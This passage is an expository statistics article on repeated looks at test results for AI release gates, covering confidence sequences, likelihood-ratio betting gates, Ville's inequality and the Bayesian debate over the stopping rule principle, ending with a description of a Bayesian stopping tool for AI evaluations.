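Spending functions let a team change the number and timing of its looks, as long as the results do not influence the change. In practice, a board that sees a promising trend may want to meet again sooner. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect on the error rate with the common spending functions, even if the board more than doubles the frequency of its looks. At worst, deliberate abuse of a badly chosen function can double the error rate.

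This tolerance applies only if each added look uses the limit from the spending function. Suppose a team adopts the version with 2% per point but releases the system after a clean record at trial 29 because the ordinary 95% bound is below 10%. If it would do this whenever the record was clean at trial 29, its false-release probability would be 7.3% instead of 4.9%.

An extra look after the planned end is also a problem, because the planned looks already use up the 5% allowed probability of false release. If the team reaches trial 103 with five failures, it might continue to trial 117, where five failures would again meet the 2% limit. A policy of allowing this extension raises the false-release probability to 5.4%, and each further extension adds more. A team that expects to want extensions should reserve part of the 5% for them before the first trial, or use a bound designed for an unlimited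 number of looks.

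## What bound survives a look after every trial?

A bound that permits any number of looks has to be right at every sample size in the same run. Write *C*ₙ for the interval that a team reports after *n* trials. A fixed-sample interval satisfies

$$P_p(p\in C_n)\ge 0.95\quad\text{for every }n$$

A confidence sequence, like the two tested in the poker simulation, moves "for every *n*" inside the probability:

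$$P_p(p\in C_n\ \text{for every }n)\ge 0.95$$

With a 95% confidence sequence, at most 5% of runs ever produce an interval that misses the true failure rate. A false release at the running gate requires such an interval, so the probability of a false release stays at or below 5% however long the trials continue.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this guarantee holds at any random time, including one chosen with knowledge of later results. After the run has ended, a reviewer can therefore pick any look, and a team can report the lowest upper bound it has seen so far.

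The misplaced "for every *n*" has caused errors even in research on software verification. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that simulate a system, compute confidence intervals for its unknown probabilities, and repeat until the result is precise enough. Six of the seven earlier methods it lists reused the full error allowance at every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The seventh divided the allowance correctly on paper, but incorrectly in its code because of a bug. The loss of coverage may have been small in practice, because these methods stop at a set precision rather than at a favourable result.

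Howard and colleagues trace confidence sequences back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. Robbins had shown in 1952 that repeated tests eventually reject a true hypothesis. The main tools, Ville's 1939 inequality for betting games and Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, are older. Inverting Wald's test gives intervals that are valid at every look but never shrink to zero width, because the test compares the data with only one alternative. Darling, Robbins and others solved this by averaging over many alternatives. Howard and colleagues extended the approach to data whose exact distribution is unknown.

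### A bet against the 10% limit

We can build a valid rule for the running gate from a bet. A team starts with 1 unit and bets on each trial that the system fails less often than the requirement allows. The team sets its stakes by comparing the 10% limit with a guess at the system's true failure rate, here 1%.

A trial without a failure has probability 0.99 under the guess and 0.90 at the limit, so it multiplies the team's holdings by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A failure has probability 0.01 under the guess and 0.10 at the limit, so it multiplies them by 0.1. After *n* trials with *x* failures, the team holds

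$$M_n=1.1^{\,n-x}\times 0.1^{\,x}$$

This number is the likelihood ratio of the two rates. It measures how many times more probable the results are if the failure rate is 1% than if it is 10%. The gate releases the system as soon as *M*ₙ reaches 20.

Whatever has happened so far, the expected holdings after one more trial are

$$E[M_{n+1}\mid\text{first }n\text{ trials}]=M_n\big[(1-p)\times 1.1+p\times 0.1\big]=M_n(1.1-p)$$

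If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the factor 1.1 − *p* equals 1 and the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the factor is below 1 and the team loses money on average. The expected value of *M*ₙ therefore never rises above its starting value of 1 for any system that fails the requirement.

The team's expected holdings are still at most 1 if it chooses when to stop, because stopping is the same as multiplying the holdings by 1 at every later trial. Statisticians call a nonnegative measure of evidence an e-process if its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time.

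### Ville's inequality

The 5% limit now follows in a few lines. Let the team stop when its holdings first reach 20, or at trial *N* if they haven't reached 20 by then. Its expected holdings at that point are at most 1. In the runs that reached 20, it holds at least 20, and in all other runs it holds at least 0. Therefore

$$20\times P(M_n\text{ reaches 20 by trial }N)\le 1$$

and the probability is at most 1/20, or 5%. The limit doesn't depend on *N*, so it also applies if the trials never end. This is Ville's inequality. To allow an error of α, the gate uses a threshold of 1/α.

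The bet has one stake for the whole run, with no money added later, whereas the running gate adds a new chance of error at every release point. A lucky streak increases the holdings, but a failure takes away 90% of them.

The release points follow from solving *M*ₙ ≥ 20 for each number of failures.

| Failures | Running gate, trials | Likelihood-ratio gate, trials | Chance of first release here at *p* = 10% |
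|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 46 | 57 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 61 | 82 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 76 | 107 | 0.1% |

If the trials continue without limit, the likelihood-ratio gate has a 4.8% chance of releasing a system whose true failure rate is 10%, whereas the running gate is certain to release it. The chance is slightly below 5% because the holdings usually jump past 20. For example, they reach 21.1 after 32 clean trials. If the system fails 12% of the time, the likelihood-ratio gate has a 2.1% chance of releasing it.

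With no failures, the likelihood-ratio gate needs only three more trials than the invalid gate. The difference grows with each failure because one failure cancels the gains from about 24 clean trials. A system that fails 2% of the time is certain to pass the likelihood-ratio gate eventually, after 64 trials on average. The gate with five planned release points and a 2% error at each takes 56 trials on average, but it holds back 4.3% of such systems at trial 103. The likelihood-ratio gate releases 89% of them by trial 107 and can continue testing the rest without a new allowance for error.

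### When the guess is wrong

The proof does not depend on the guess that the system fails 1% of the time. The expected holdings are calculated at the true failure rate, and the argument works for any guess below 10%. A poor guess cannot raise the false-release probability above 5%, but it can delay or prevent the release of a good system.

| Guessed rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures | True rates at which release is certain |
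|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | never | never | only 0% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 74 | 119 | below 2.2% |
| 1% | 32 | 57 | 82 | below 4.0% |
| 5% | 56 | 70 | 84 | below 7.2% |

A guess of 0% reproduces the fixed plan of 29 trials without a failure, because the first failure permanently reduces the holdings to zero. With a guess of 5%, excellent systems take longer to pass the gate, but a system can still pass after occasional failures.

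The last column matters when a system is only moderately better than the limit. With a guess of 1%, the gate needs about 25 trials for each additional failure. A system that fails 5% of the time meets the requirement, but it fails about once every 20 trials, so its evidence tends to fall and it has only about a 53% chance of ever being released. A team that uses this gate should therefore set a maximum number of trials for practical reasons, even though the error guarantee doesn't require one.

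The team must choose its guess before seeing the results the guess applies to. If it used whichever rate best fitted all the data at each look, it would release a system after 29 clean trials or after 56 trials with one failure. These two release points alone give a false-release probability of 5.6%. The team can still change its guess during the run, if each new guess uses only earlier trials. Two of Kueffner and colleagues' methods do this, estimating the rate as the data arrive.

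### A sequence that needs no guess

A team can divide its starting unit equally among all possible failure rates between 0% and 100% instead of choosing one guess. It bets each share on the corresponding rate and adds up the results. A sum of fair bets is still a fair bet, so Ville's inequality applies to the total.

To turn this into a confidence sequence, the team places the same set of bets against every candidate rate *q*, not only against 10%. After *x* failures in *n* trials, its holdings against *q* are

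$$M_n(q)=\frac{\int_0^1 u^x(1-u)^{n-x}\,du}{q^x(1-q)^{n-x}}$$

The integral equals 1 divided by (*n* + 1) times the binomial coefficient, so the expression simplifies to

$$M_n(q)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\,P_q(X_n=x)}$$

where the probability in the denominator is the ordinary binomial probability of exactly *x* failures. The sequence excludes *q* once that probability is at most 0.05/(*n* + 1). For the true rate, Ville's inequality limits the chance that this ever happens to 5%. This is the beta-binomial mixture sequence with uniform weights. Kueffner and colleagues implemented the same calculation as their "BetaTest".

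With no failures in *n* trials, the upper bound excludes a 10% failure rate when (*n* + 1) × 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05. This value is 0.053 after 68 trials and 0.049 after 69, so the bound first falls below 10% after 69 trials without a failure. With one, two or three failures, it takes 94, 116 or 135 trials, respectively.

Much of this wait comes from the bets on high failure rates. The uniform mixture is equivalent to a gate that starts by guessing a 50% failure rate and revises the guess after every trial. A clean first trial therefore counts as evidence for the 10% rate, because that rate makes a clean trial more likely than the 50% guess does. The holdings fall to about 0.26 by the ninth clean trial and do not return to 1 until the 34th.

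Bets on rates above the limit are useless for a release gate, so the team can spread its unit equally over rates from 0% to 10%. Release then takes 43 trials with no failures, or 66, 85 and 103 trials with one, two and three failures. The bets are still fair or unfavourable for every system that fails the requirement, so the 5% limit holds. Compared with a guess of 1%, this gate takes 11 more trials to release a system with no failures, but four fewer to release one with three. It will also eventually release any system whose true rate is below 10%, including the one that fails 5% of the time. This seems the better default for a team with no good reason to expect a particular rate.

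### Why another valid sequence needs 889 clean trials

A simpler construction adds up the errors of all the looks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it for experiments that test explanations of a neural network's internal workings. Researchers often watch the results of such experiments as they arrive. At trial *n*, the interval extends *b*ₙ to each side of the observed rate, where

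$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

*b*ₙ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measurement between 0 and 1. The error probabilities δₙ add up to δ because the sum of 1/*n*² over all *n* is π²/6. The chance of an error on at least one look is therefore at most δ.

With no failures, the upper bound of a 95% confidence sequence first falls below 10% after 889 trials. The table lists the reasons separately, using two-sided 95% intervals throughout.

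| Method | Looks | Clean trials needed to exclude 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | one, planned | 36 |
| Asiaee's betting sequence | any number | 64 |
| Uniform mixture | any number | 69 |
| Clopper-Pearson with error δₙ | any number | 133 |
| Hoeffding | one, planned | 185 |
| Hoeffding with error δₙ | any number | 889 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare failures even when the data are checked only once. When the true failure rate is 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks by 10% with each trial. Hoeffding's upper bound on that probability is exp(−0.02*n*), which shrinks by only about 2%. The bound is loose because it must also hold for measurements that vary as much as fair coin flips, and it doesn't use the lower variance of rare failures.

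Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, measured this waste in simulations with a true rate of 25% and up to 3,000 observations. Hoeffding's bound was allowed to fail 5% of the time at each sample size but failed only 0.2% of the time on average. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, failed 0.6% of the time, and a sharper bound by Bentkus failed 1.4% of the time. In their applications, the confidence sequence they based on Bentkus's bound needed roughly half as many samples as the older ones.

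The error schedule accounts for the rest of the extra trials. By trial 889, δₙ is about 1 in 26 million. The logarithm in Hoeffding's formula is then nearly five times as large as for a single 95% interval, so the team needs nearly five times as many trials. Adding the errors counts some runs more than once, as it did with the equal division among five release points, and here neighbouring looks share nearly all their data.

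A poorly chosen schedule can make a release impossible. Suppose a team halves the permitted error after every trial, allowing 2.5% at the first, 1.25% at the second and so on, for a total of 5%. At a 10% failure rate, the probability of a clean record falls by only a tenth with each trial. It never drops below the permitted error, so the team can never rule out that failure rate. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, with evenly spaced looks, any such exponential schedule prevents standard confidence intervals from shrinking to zero width.

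Asiaee's alternative is a betting sequence, which adapts to the variance of the data. For a 10% limit, it resembles the likelihood-ratio gate but places smaller bets, risking at most 45% of its holdings on a trial to gain 5%, where the likelihood-ratio gate risks 90% to gain 10%. It starts with no bet and adjusts the stake as results arrive. With Asiaee's settings, it needs 64 clean trials to clear the limit, about one-fourteenth as many as the Hoeffding version. In his own experiments, betting sequences reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding version.

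### The price of unlimited looks

Howard and colleagues found that a well-chosen confidence sequence stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. Users have to choose the sample size at which the sequence should be narrowest, because tightening it there loosens it at other sizes. For one common type, the 95% interval extends 3.0 standard errors to each side at the chosen size and 3.6 with 100 times as much data, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

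For a failure rate well away from zero, an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so an interval 1.5 times as wide needs about 2.3 times as many trials to reach the same precision. With no failures, the upper bound shrinks almost in proportion to the number of trials, so the same increase in width requires fewer extra trials. In the running example, the uniform mixture needs 1.9 times as many clean trials as a single two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

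*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested automatic gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. The gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. The 95% Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the false acceptance rate. The uniform mixture would give 3.9%, which is 2.2 times as high but would remain valid with a look after every test.

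Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on complete verification tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. They scored each method by how many samples it needed relative to the best method for each task, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best method, which tests the final value directly | 1.3 |
| Beta mixture | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson with error δₙ | 2.1 |
| Hoeffding with error δₙ | 3.3 |
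| Earlier published method, reimplemented | 50 |

The beta mixture needed less than half as many samples as the Hoeffding sequence, a much smaller advantage than the 13-fold difference for clean records at the 10% limit. The tasks involve many probabilities at once, and Hoeffding's inequality loses little when a probability is near one half. The score of 50 also reflects differences in how the older method chose its samples, so it doesn't measure the benefit of confidence sequences alone.

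The bound is wider partly because it covers sample sizes that nobody will reach. When the true failure rate is 10%, a gate based on the uniform mixture has only a 0.15% probability of releasing the system by trial 135. Much of the unused error allowance covers later looks and the lower side of the interval. The mixture over rates below 10% uses more of the allowance early, with a false-release probability of 2.0% by trial 103.

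Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, aim to recover this lost precision. A confidence horizon is valid at every look between a starting sample size and a fixed multiple of it, but not beyond. If the multiple is 1, the horizon is an ordinary confidence interval, and as the multiple grows without limit, the guarantee approaches that of a confidence sequence. Two of their designs are continuous versions of the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming limits. All their designs rely on large-sample approximations, but a team with a firm maximum number of trials can instead calculate the exact probability of error across its planned looks.

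### What the trials must satisfy

The uniform mixture assumes a constant failure rate, but the likelihood-ratio gate still gives a clear guarantee if the rate moves. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that trial *i* fails, given everything that happened before it. The expected holdings then change by a factor of 1.1 − *p*ᵢ at each trial. For a given average rate, the product of these factors is largest when all the *p*ᵢ are equal, so

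$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1.1-p_i)\le(1.1-\bar p_n)^n$$

where the barred *p* is the average over the first *n* trials. If that average is 10% or more, the right side is at most 1. The probability that the gate ever releases a system while its average rate so far is 10% or more is therefore at most 5%. Howard and colleagues prove a similar result for any measurement with known limits: their sequences cover the running average of the expected values, and the observations need not be independent.

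The average failure rate over past trials may differ greatly from the failure rate of the system that users will receive. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time for 20 trials, and an update then raises its failure rate to 20%. At trial 32, the average rate is 8.75%. That average meets the 10% requirement, but a team that releases the system then would give users a version that fails twice as often as the requirement allows. The team should therefore start a new bet after a change to the system.

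Dependence between trials can break the guarantee. For example, a system might fail on 10% of prompts and be tested on a set that contains ten near-copies of each prompt, run one after another with the same result. The first 32 trials then cover only four different prompts. The system has a 66% chance of passing all four, in which case the gate releases it. The average of the *p*ᵢ is low in these runs because a copy of a prompt that has just passed cannot fail, so the average no longer describes how the system performs on new prompts. Counting each group of copies as one trial restores the guarantee.

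The test cases must also represent the cases that matter. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their collection of damaged work to repair the gates before measuring them. When they left the gates unchanged and tested them on new kinds of damage, the false acceptance rate was 23.3%. No bound calculated from the original 209 results could have shown this, whether or not it allowed for repeated looks.

Sometimes testing itself changes the quantity being estimated. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study the probability that the next session reveals a new type of failure. This probability can only fall as testers discover more types. At first it is usually above the release threshold, so a bet that it is below the threshold loses money early. Their method therefore starts a new small bet at every trial and adds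 up the holdings, so early losses do not hide later evidence.

Testing can stop once the upper bound falls below the threshold, and the error is still controlled over all looks. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a standard single-look bound, so a confidence sequence can be narrower than a fixed-sample bound if the latter is loose. The basic method requires independent test inputs drawn from the same distribution as real use, though an extension corrects for known differences between the test and real-use distributions.

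Asymptotic confidence sequences make weaker assumptions about the data than exact methods do, but their guarantee is only approximate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced them for problems where exact methods are unavailable, such as estimating the effect of a treatment from observational data. Their coverage approaches the stated level only as the sample size at the first look grows, and the one in the poker simulation had a higher error rate than stated.

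They are particularly unsuitable for a gate on rare failures. Their width is proportional to the standard deviation estimated from the data, which is zero when there have been no failures, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as the Wald interval does. If the first look came at trial 20, the gate would release every system that had not yet failed, and a system that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials. For pass/fail trials, the likelihood-ratio and beta-binomial methods avoid this problem and are no harder to calculate.

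## Does a Bayesian interval escape the problem?

Some statisticians argue on Bayesian grounds that a team may look at its data as often as it likes and stop at any point, without any correction. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each failure rate is before the trials, and uses the results to update it to a posterior distribution. A range that contains 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval.

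The claim is correct for the posterior distribution, which doesn't depend on why the trials ended. But this doesn't give a credible interval the coverage of a confidence interval. With the most common simple prior, a Bayesian version of the running gate releases bad systems slightly more often than the Clopper-Pearson version.

### Why the stopping rule drops out

Bayes' theorem uses the data only through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results as a function of the failure rate *p*. Take a release at trial 46 with one failure. If the team had fixed 46 trials in advance, the failure could have come at any of them, and the probability of this result would be 46*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁵. The running gate leaves only 29 of those positions, so the probability is 29*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁵. With a prior density π(*p*), the posterior density is

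$$\pi(p\mid\text{data})=\frac{\pi(p)\,L(p)}{\int_0^1\pi(q)\,L(q)\,dq}$$

where *L* is the likelihood. The factor 46 or 29 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A stopping rule determines which sequences of results can occur, but it doesn't change how the probability of a given sequence varies with *p*.

Berger and Wolpert (1988) generalize this in their book *The Likelihood Principle*. The likelihood principle holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood function, so two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. It implies the stopping rule principle, that the reason for stopping has no bearing on what the collected data show about *p*. The reason may depend on the data in any way, but it must not bring in other information about *p*. If a tester stops because a colleague has seen the system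 fail elsewhere, the colleague's report is also evidence about *p*.

Berger and Wolpert illustrate the alternative with a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations. Their mean is 2 standard errors from zero, enough for significance at the 5% level. The statistician asks what he would have done if the result had not been significant, and he says he would have taken another 100 observations. That plan allows two looks, which raises the limit to 2.18 standard errors, so he has to collect the second batch. He returns with a result of 2.2 standard errors, and the statistician asks the same question. His answer now depends on whether his grant is renewed, so the significance of data he already has depends on a funding decision.

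Berger and Wolpert also offer an argument from decision theory against adjusting for the stopping rule. Suppose a coin toss chooses between two stopping rules, and an analyst who adjusts for the rule would estimate *p* differently from the same data under each. Replacing both estimates with their average would give a smaller expected squared error at every true rate. This argument does not carry over directly to a gate, because there is no average of releasing a system and holding it, although they say that it often extends to other kinds of loss.

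The freedom to stop at any time has practical appeal. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), quoted by Berger and Wolpert, wrote that many experimenters would like to collect data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or run out of time, money or patience. Anscombe (1963) wrote that "sequential analysis is a hoax" in a review of Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*. He argued that the long-run error rates of a test are the wrong tool for interpreting data and that analysts should follow the likelihood principle instead.

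### The error-statistical reply

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends the opposite view. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), she describes a sequential trial's actual significance level as the probability of a nominally significant result at some look, up to the point where the trial stops. She argues that this probability is needed to control errors before the data arrive, and to get a *p*-value relevant to the conclusion drawn afterward.

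Her *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012) describes a case where the two views conflict. Two experimenters each have 169 observations with a mean 1.96 standard errors from zero. One planned to take 169 observations, while the other sampled until the mean was that far from zero, which happened at observation 169. The two results are equivalent under the likelihood principle. But if the true mean is zero, the first experimenter had a 5% chance of a mean at least that far from zero, while the second had somewhere between a 37% and 53% chance of reaching that distance by observation 169, according to Pocock's figures.

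In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo discusses a passage in which Edwards, Lindman and Savage apply their principle even to a stopping criterion that is "sure to be satisfied sooner or later". Mayo argues that the stopping rule matters in exactly this case, because a persistent experimenter can find evidence against a true hypothesis. The running gate is such a case when the failure rate is exactly 10%.

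Peter Armitage had already made this objection in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against them. If an investigator deliberately stopped once the data were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". George Barnard, who had introduced the stopping rule principle in the 1940s, told the same meeting that he now accepted it only when the alternatives are specified. He thought that someone asking only whether the data fit one hypothesis, with no alternative in mind, should take the stopping rule into account. This exception doesn't apply to a Bayesian gate, because every failure rate from 0 to 100% is a specified alternative.

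Barnard originally argued that an experimenter's intentions are locked up in his head and cannot matter to those who judge the data. At an automated release gate, those intentions are in the source code, where a reviewer can read them. The grant story therefore has less force here than in a laboratory, though it still has some because teams override gates and extend tests.

Berger and Wolpert also grant that anyone choosing between two sequential designs has to consider the stopping rules. A release gate is a design that a team chooses before the trials and may apply to many systems, so even someone who accepts the stopping rule principle has reason to ask how often a proposed gate would release a bad system. The principle makes that frequency irrelevant only to interpreting the results of one finished run.

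### The running gate with a uniform prior

Suppose a team starts with a uniform prior, under which all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible, and releases the system as soon as the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 10% reaches 95%. After *x* failures in *n* trials, the posterior density of the failure rate *p* is proportional to *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ, which is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1.

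We can find the release points without any numerical integration. Drop *n* + 1 points at random between 0 and 1 and look at the one in position *x* + 1 from the left. For it to lie at *u*, *x* of the other *n* points must fall below *u* and *n* − *x* above, so its density is also proportional to *u*ˣ(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ˣ. It has the same distribution as *p* under the posterior. It lies below 0.1 exactly when at least *x* + 1 of the *n* + 1 points do, and the number of points below 0.1 is binomial. Therefore

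$$P(p<0.1\mid x\text{ failures in }n\text{ trials})=1-P_{0.1}(X_{n+1}\le x)$$

The left side reaches 95% when a system with a 10% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of *x* or fewer failures in *n* + 1 trials, which is the Clopper-Pearson condition for that many trials. The Bayesian gate therefore releases at trials 28, 45, 60, 75 and 88, always one trial before the Clopper-Pearson gate, as if the uniform prior had added one trial without a failure.

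The false-release probability follows from the same count of sequences as before, with the earlier release points.

| Trial | Failures | Posterior probability of a rate of 10% or more | Chance of first release here at *p* = 10% | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 45 | 1 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 2 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| 75 | 3 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| 88 | 4 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

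Under a gate that uses this posterior, a system that fails 10% of the time has a 12.4% chance of release by trial 88, compared with 11.5% by trial 89 under the Clopper-Pearson gate. If testing continues without limit, both gates are certain to release it. A team that replaces Clopper-Pearson with this posterior because "Bayesian intervals allow peeking" therefore slightly increases the chance of releasing such a system within about 90 trials.

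### What the 95% refers to

The posterior column in the table is nevertheless correct for systems drawn from the prior. If 10,000 systems had true failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 1,000 would meet the requirement. By trial 88 the gate would release 651 systems, of which 31 would have a failure rate of 10% or more. Those 31 are 4.8% of the releases, within the promised 5%.

This holds for any stopping rule. Among the systems that reach a given release point, the share that are bad equals the posterior probability in the table, so the share among all releases is an average of probabilities no higher than 5%. Statisticians call this calibration. The 95% upper bounds are also calibrated, because the true rate lies below the bound for 95% of systems drawn from the prior, whatever rule ends the trials.

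The 31 bad systems released are only 0.34% of the 9,000, whereas a system that fails exactly 10% of the time has a 12.4% chance of release. The figures differ because most of the 9,000 fail far more often than 10% of the time, and the gate almost never releases those.

Leonard Savage made the same point to Armitage, who had asked whether a Bayesian could also sample until the data supported a false conclusion. Savage described an urn with either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter draws with replacement until the likelihood ratio favours the mostly red urn by at least 10 to 1. Each red draw multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black draw divides it by 3, so he needs three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that he ever reaches that lead is 1/27, below the general limit of 1/10.

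Ville's inequality also applies to the Bayesian gate. Under the uniform prior, the odds that a system meets the requirement start at 1 to 9. They must reach 19 to 1 for a release, so the data must favour a good system by a factor of at least 171. The probability that a bad system drawn from the prior ever produces such data is at most 1/171, or 0.58%, however long the trials continue.

Savage admitted that if the truth lies very close to the boundary, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He did not see this as a flaw, because the person being persuaded had been confident from the outset that the truth was not so close. At the same meeting, David Cox said he thought the Bayesian method was independent of the stopping rule because it answered a different question. His example was a test of whether a quantity is exactly zero, but his point also applies to the release gate. The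 false-release probability describes repeated tests of one system with a known failure rate, while the posterior probability describes many systems with different failure rates that all have the same test record.

For a release decision, people often want the second question answered, and a low false-release probability is not enough to answer it. Berger and Wolpert describe a test that rejects a hypothesis 1% of the time whether the hypothesis is true or false. If true and false hypotheses are equally common, half of the test's rejections are errors. The likelihood-ratio gate has a 4.8% probability of releasing a system with a failure rate of 10%, and it eventually releases every system with a rate of 2%. If 95% of candidates have the 10% rate and 5% have the 2% rate, almost half of the systems it releases have the 10% rate.

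The false-release guarantee, however, needs no assumption about where the systems come from. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior.

### Priors chosen for convenience

People use a uniform prior because it is simple and looks neutral. Few of them believe that a release candidate is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 5%, so the calibration result holds for an imaginary population of candidates whose failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

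Suppose instead that one candidate in ten still meets the requirement, failing 2% of the time, but the other nine fail 12% of the time. The bad systems are now close to the limit, as they might be if developers had already repaired the worst faults. By trial 88, the uniform-prior gate releases 97.8% of the good systems and 5.6% of the bad ones. Because there are nine times as many bad systems, they make up 34% of the releases, even though each released system had a posterior probability of at most 5% of being bad when it was released.

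If the team had looked only once, at trial 88, and released systems with at most four failures, 12% of its releases would have been bad. The wrong prior does harm in both cases, but much more when the gate can act at every trial. A team that knew the actual mixture and used it as its prior would wait for 48 trials with no failures, or 66 with one, before releasing a system. It could look after every trial, and at most 5% of its releases would be bad.

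de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found the same pattern in simulations. They began by repeating an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had concluded in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. His method was to generate data many times under two hypotheses, collect all the runs that ended with posterior odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, and check whether one hypothesis had really produced 3.5 times as many of them. The odds were accurate, even when each run continued until they reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25 observations.

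In Rouder's version, each run draws a new true effect size from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed it at a single plausible value. They used a standard Bayesian test of whether a mean differs from a known value, with a widely used default prior for the effect size. The reported odds were somewhat off at a fixed sample size and far off with optional stopping, where runs that stopped early overstated the evidence on average. Changing the assumed effect size gave similar results.

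A committed Bayesian can reply that fixing the effect tests the method against only one of the many possibilities the prior allows. De Heide and Grünwald accept this for an analyst who believes the prior enough to bet on it, but they doubt that many analysts do. Under the prior they used, a new fertilizer would have more than a 5% chance of making two-metre corn grow to eight metres. They argue that even a sincere subjectivist should want to know what happens if the prior is slightly wrong, and they conclude that optional stopping makes the answer "more brittle".

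De Heide and Grünwald's other main example concerns failure rates directly. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default for a proportion, puts extra weight near 0% and 100%. Someone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is within one percentage point of either extreme and loses 100 cents if it is between 49% and 51%. Most of the Bayesians they asked would not take the bet.

With Jeffreys' prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 10% reaches 95% after only 18 trials without a failure. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 15% chance of completing 18 trials in a row without a failure, and later looks give it more chances to reach the 95% threshold.

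Jeffreys' prior also undermines the claim that the stopping rule is irrelevant. Under its general definition, the prior depends on the experimental design, so it changes if the team stops after a set number of failures instead of a set number of trials. An analyst who follows this definition has to know the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald therefore consider the prior acceptable for fixed samples but not for more complicated stopping rules.

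#### A prior with weight on the limit

Berger and Wolpert suggest a way to bring the two sides closer. If an experimenter seems to be sampling until the data exclude a particular value, a Bayesian may suspect that the value is a real possibility and give it its own prior probability. This leaves the likelihood unchanged but can greatly change the conclusion.

Suppose a team gives a 50% prior probability to a failure rate of exactly 10% and spreads the other 50% evenly from 0 to 100%. The uniform-prior gate releases after 28 clean trials, but under this team's prior, the probability of a 10% rate has by then risen to 60%. This is because 28 clean trials are more likely at a 10% rate than under an even spread of rates, most of which are much higher. The probability of a rate of 10% or more does not fall to 5% until the 69th clean trial.

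The uniform mixture in the previous section also needed 69 clean trials, and the calculation is almost the same. For a release, the data must be at least 19 times as likely under the even spread as under the 10% rate, where the mixture required a factor of 20. By Ville's inequality, a system at the limit therefore has at most a 1/19 chance, or 5.3%, of ever being released. Few people believe that a system fails exactly 10% of the time, but the extra weight on that rate protects the gate against systems to which the uniform prior gives almost no weight.

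De Heide and Grünwald show that the Bayes factor, the ratio by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses, controls false rejections under optional stopping whenever the hypothesis under test is a single value. When the hypothesis is a range of values, such as all rates of 10% or more, the Bayes factor generally controls them only on average over the prior. A Bayesian team can therefore keep the false-release guarantee by testing a failure rate of exactly 10% and requiring a Bayes factor of 20 against it, as the likelihood-ratio gate does.

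### Optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool for AI evaluations

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, released optstop, a free tool that saves computing time by ending parts of an evaluation early. A typical evaluation runs every test item the same number of times, even after the model's score has become clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and cites the stopping rule principle as a key reason for using Bayesian inference.

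Optstop can stop repeating a single item or stop testing a whole group of items, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark. For a group of pass/fail items, it fits a hierarchical model, in which each item has its own success rate and these rates come from a common distribution. One rule stops testing when the credible interval, 97% by default, is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in the main experiment. The other stops testing when the width has levelled off, which optstop checks by fitting a line to recent widths.

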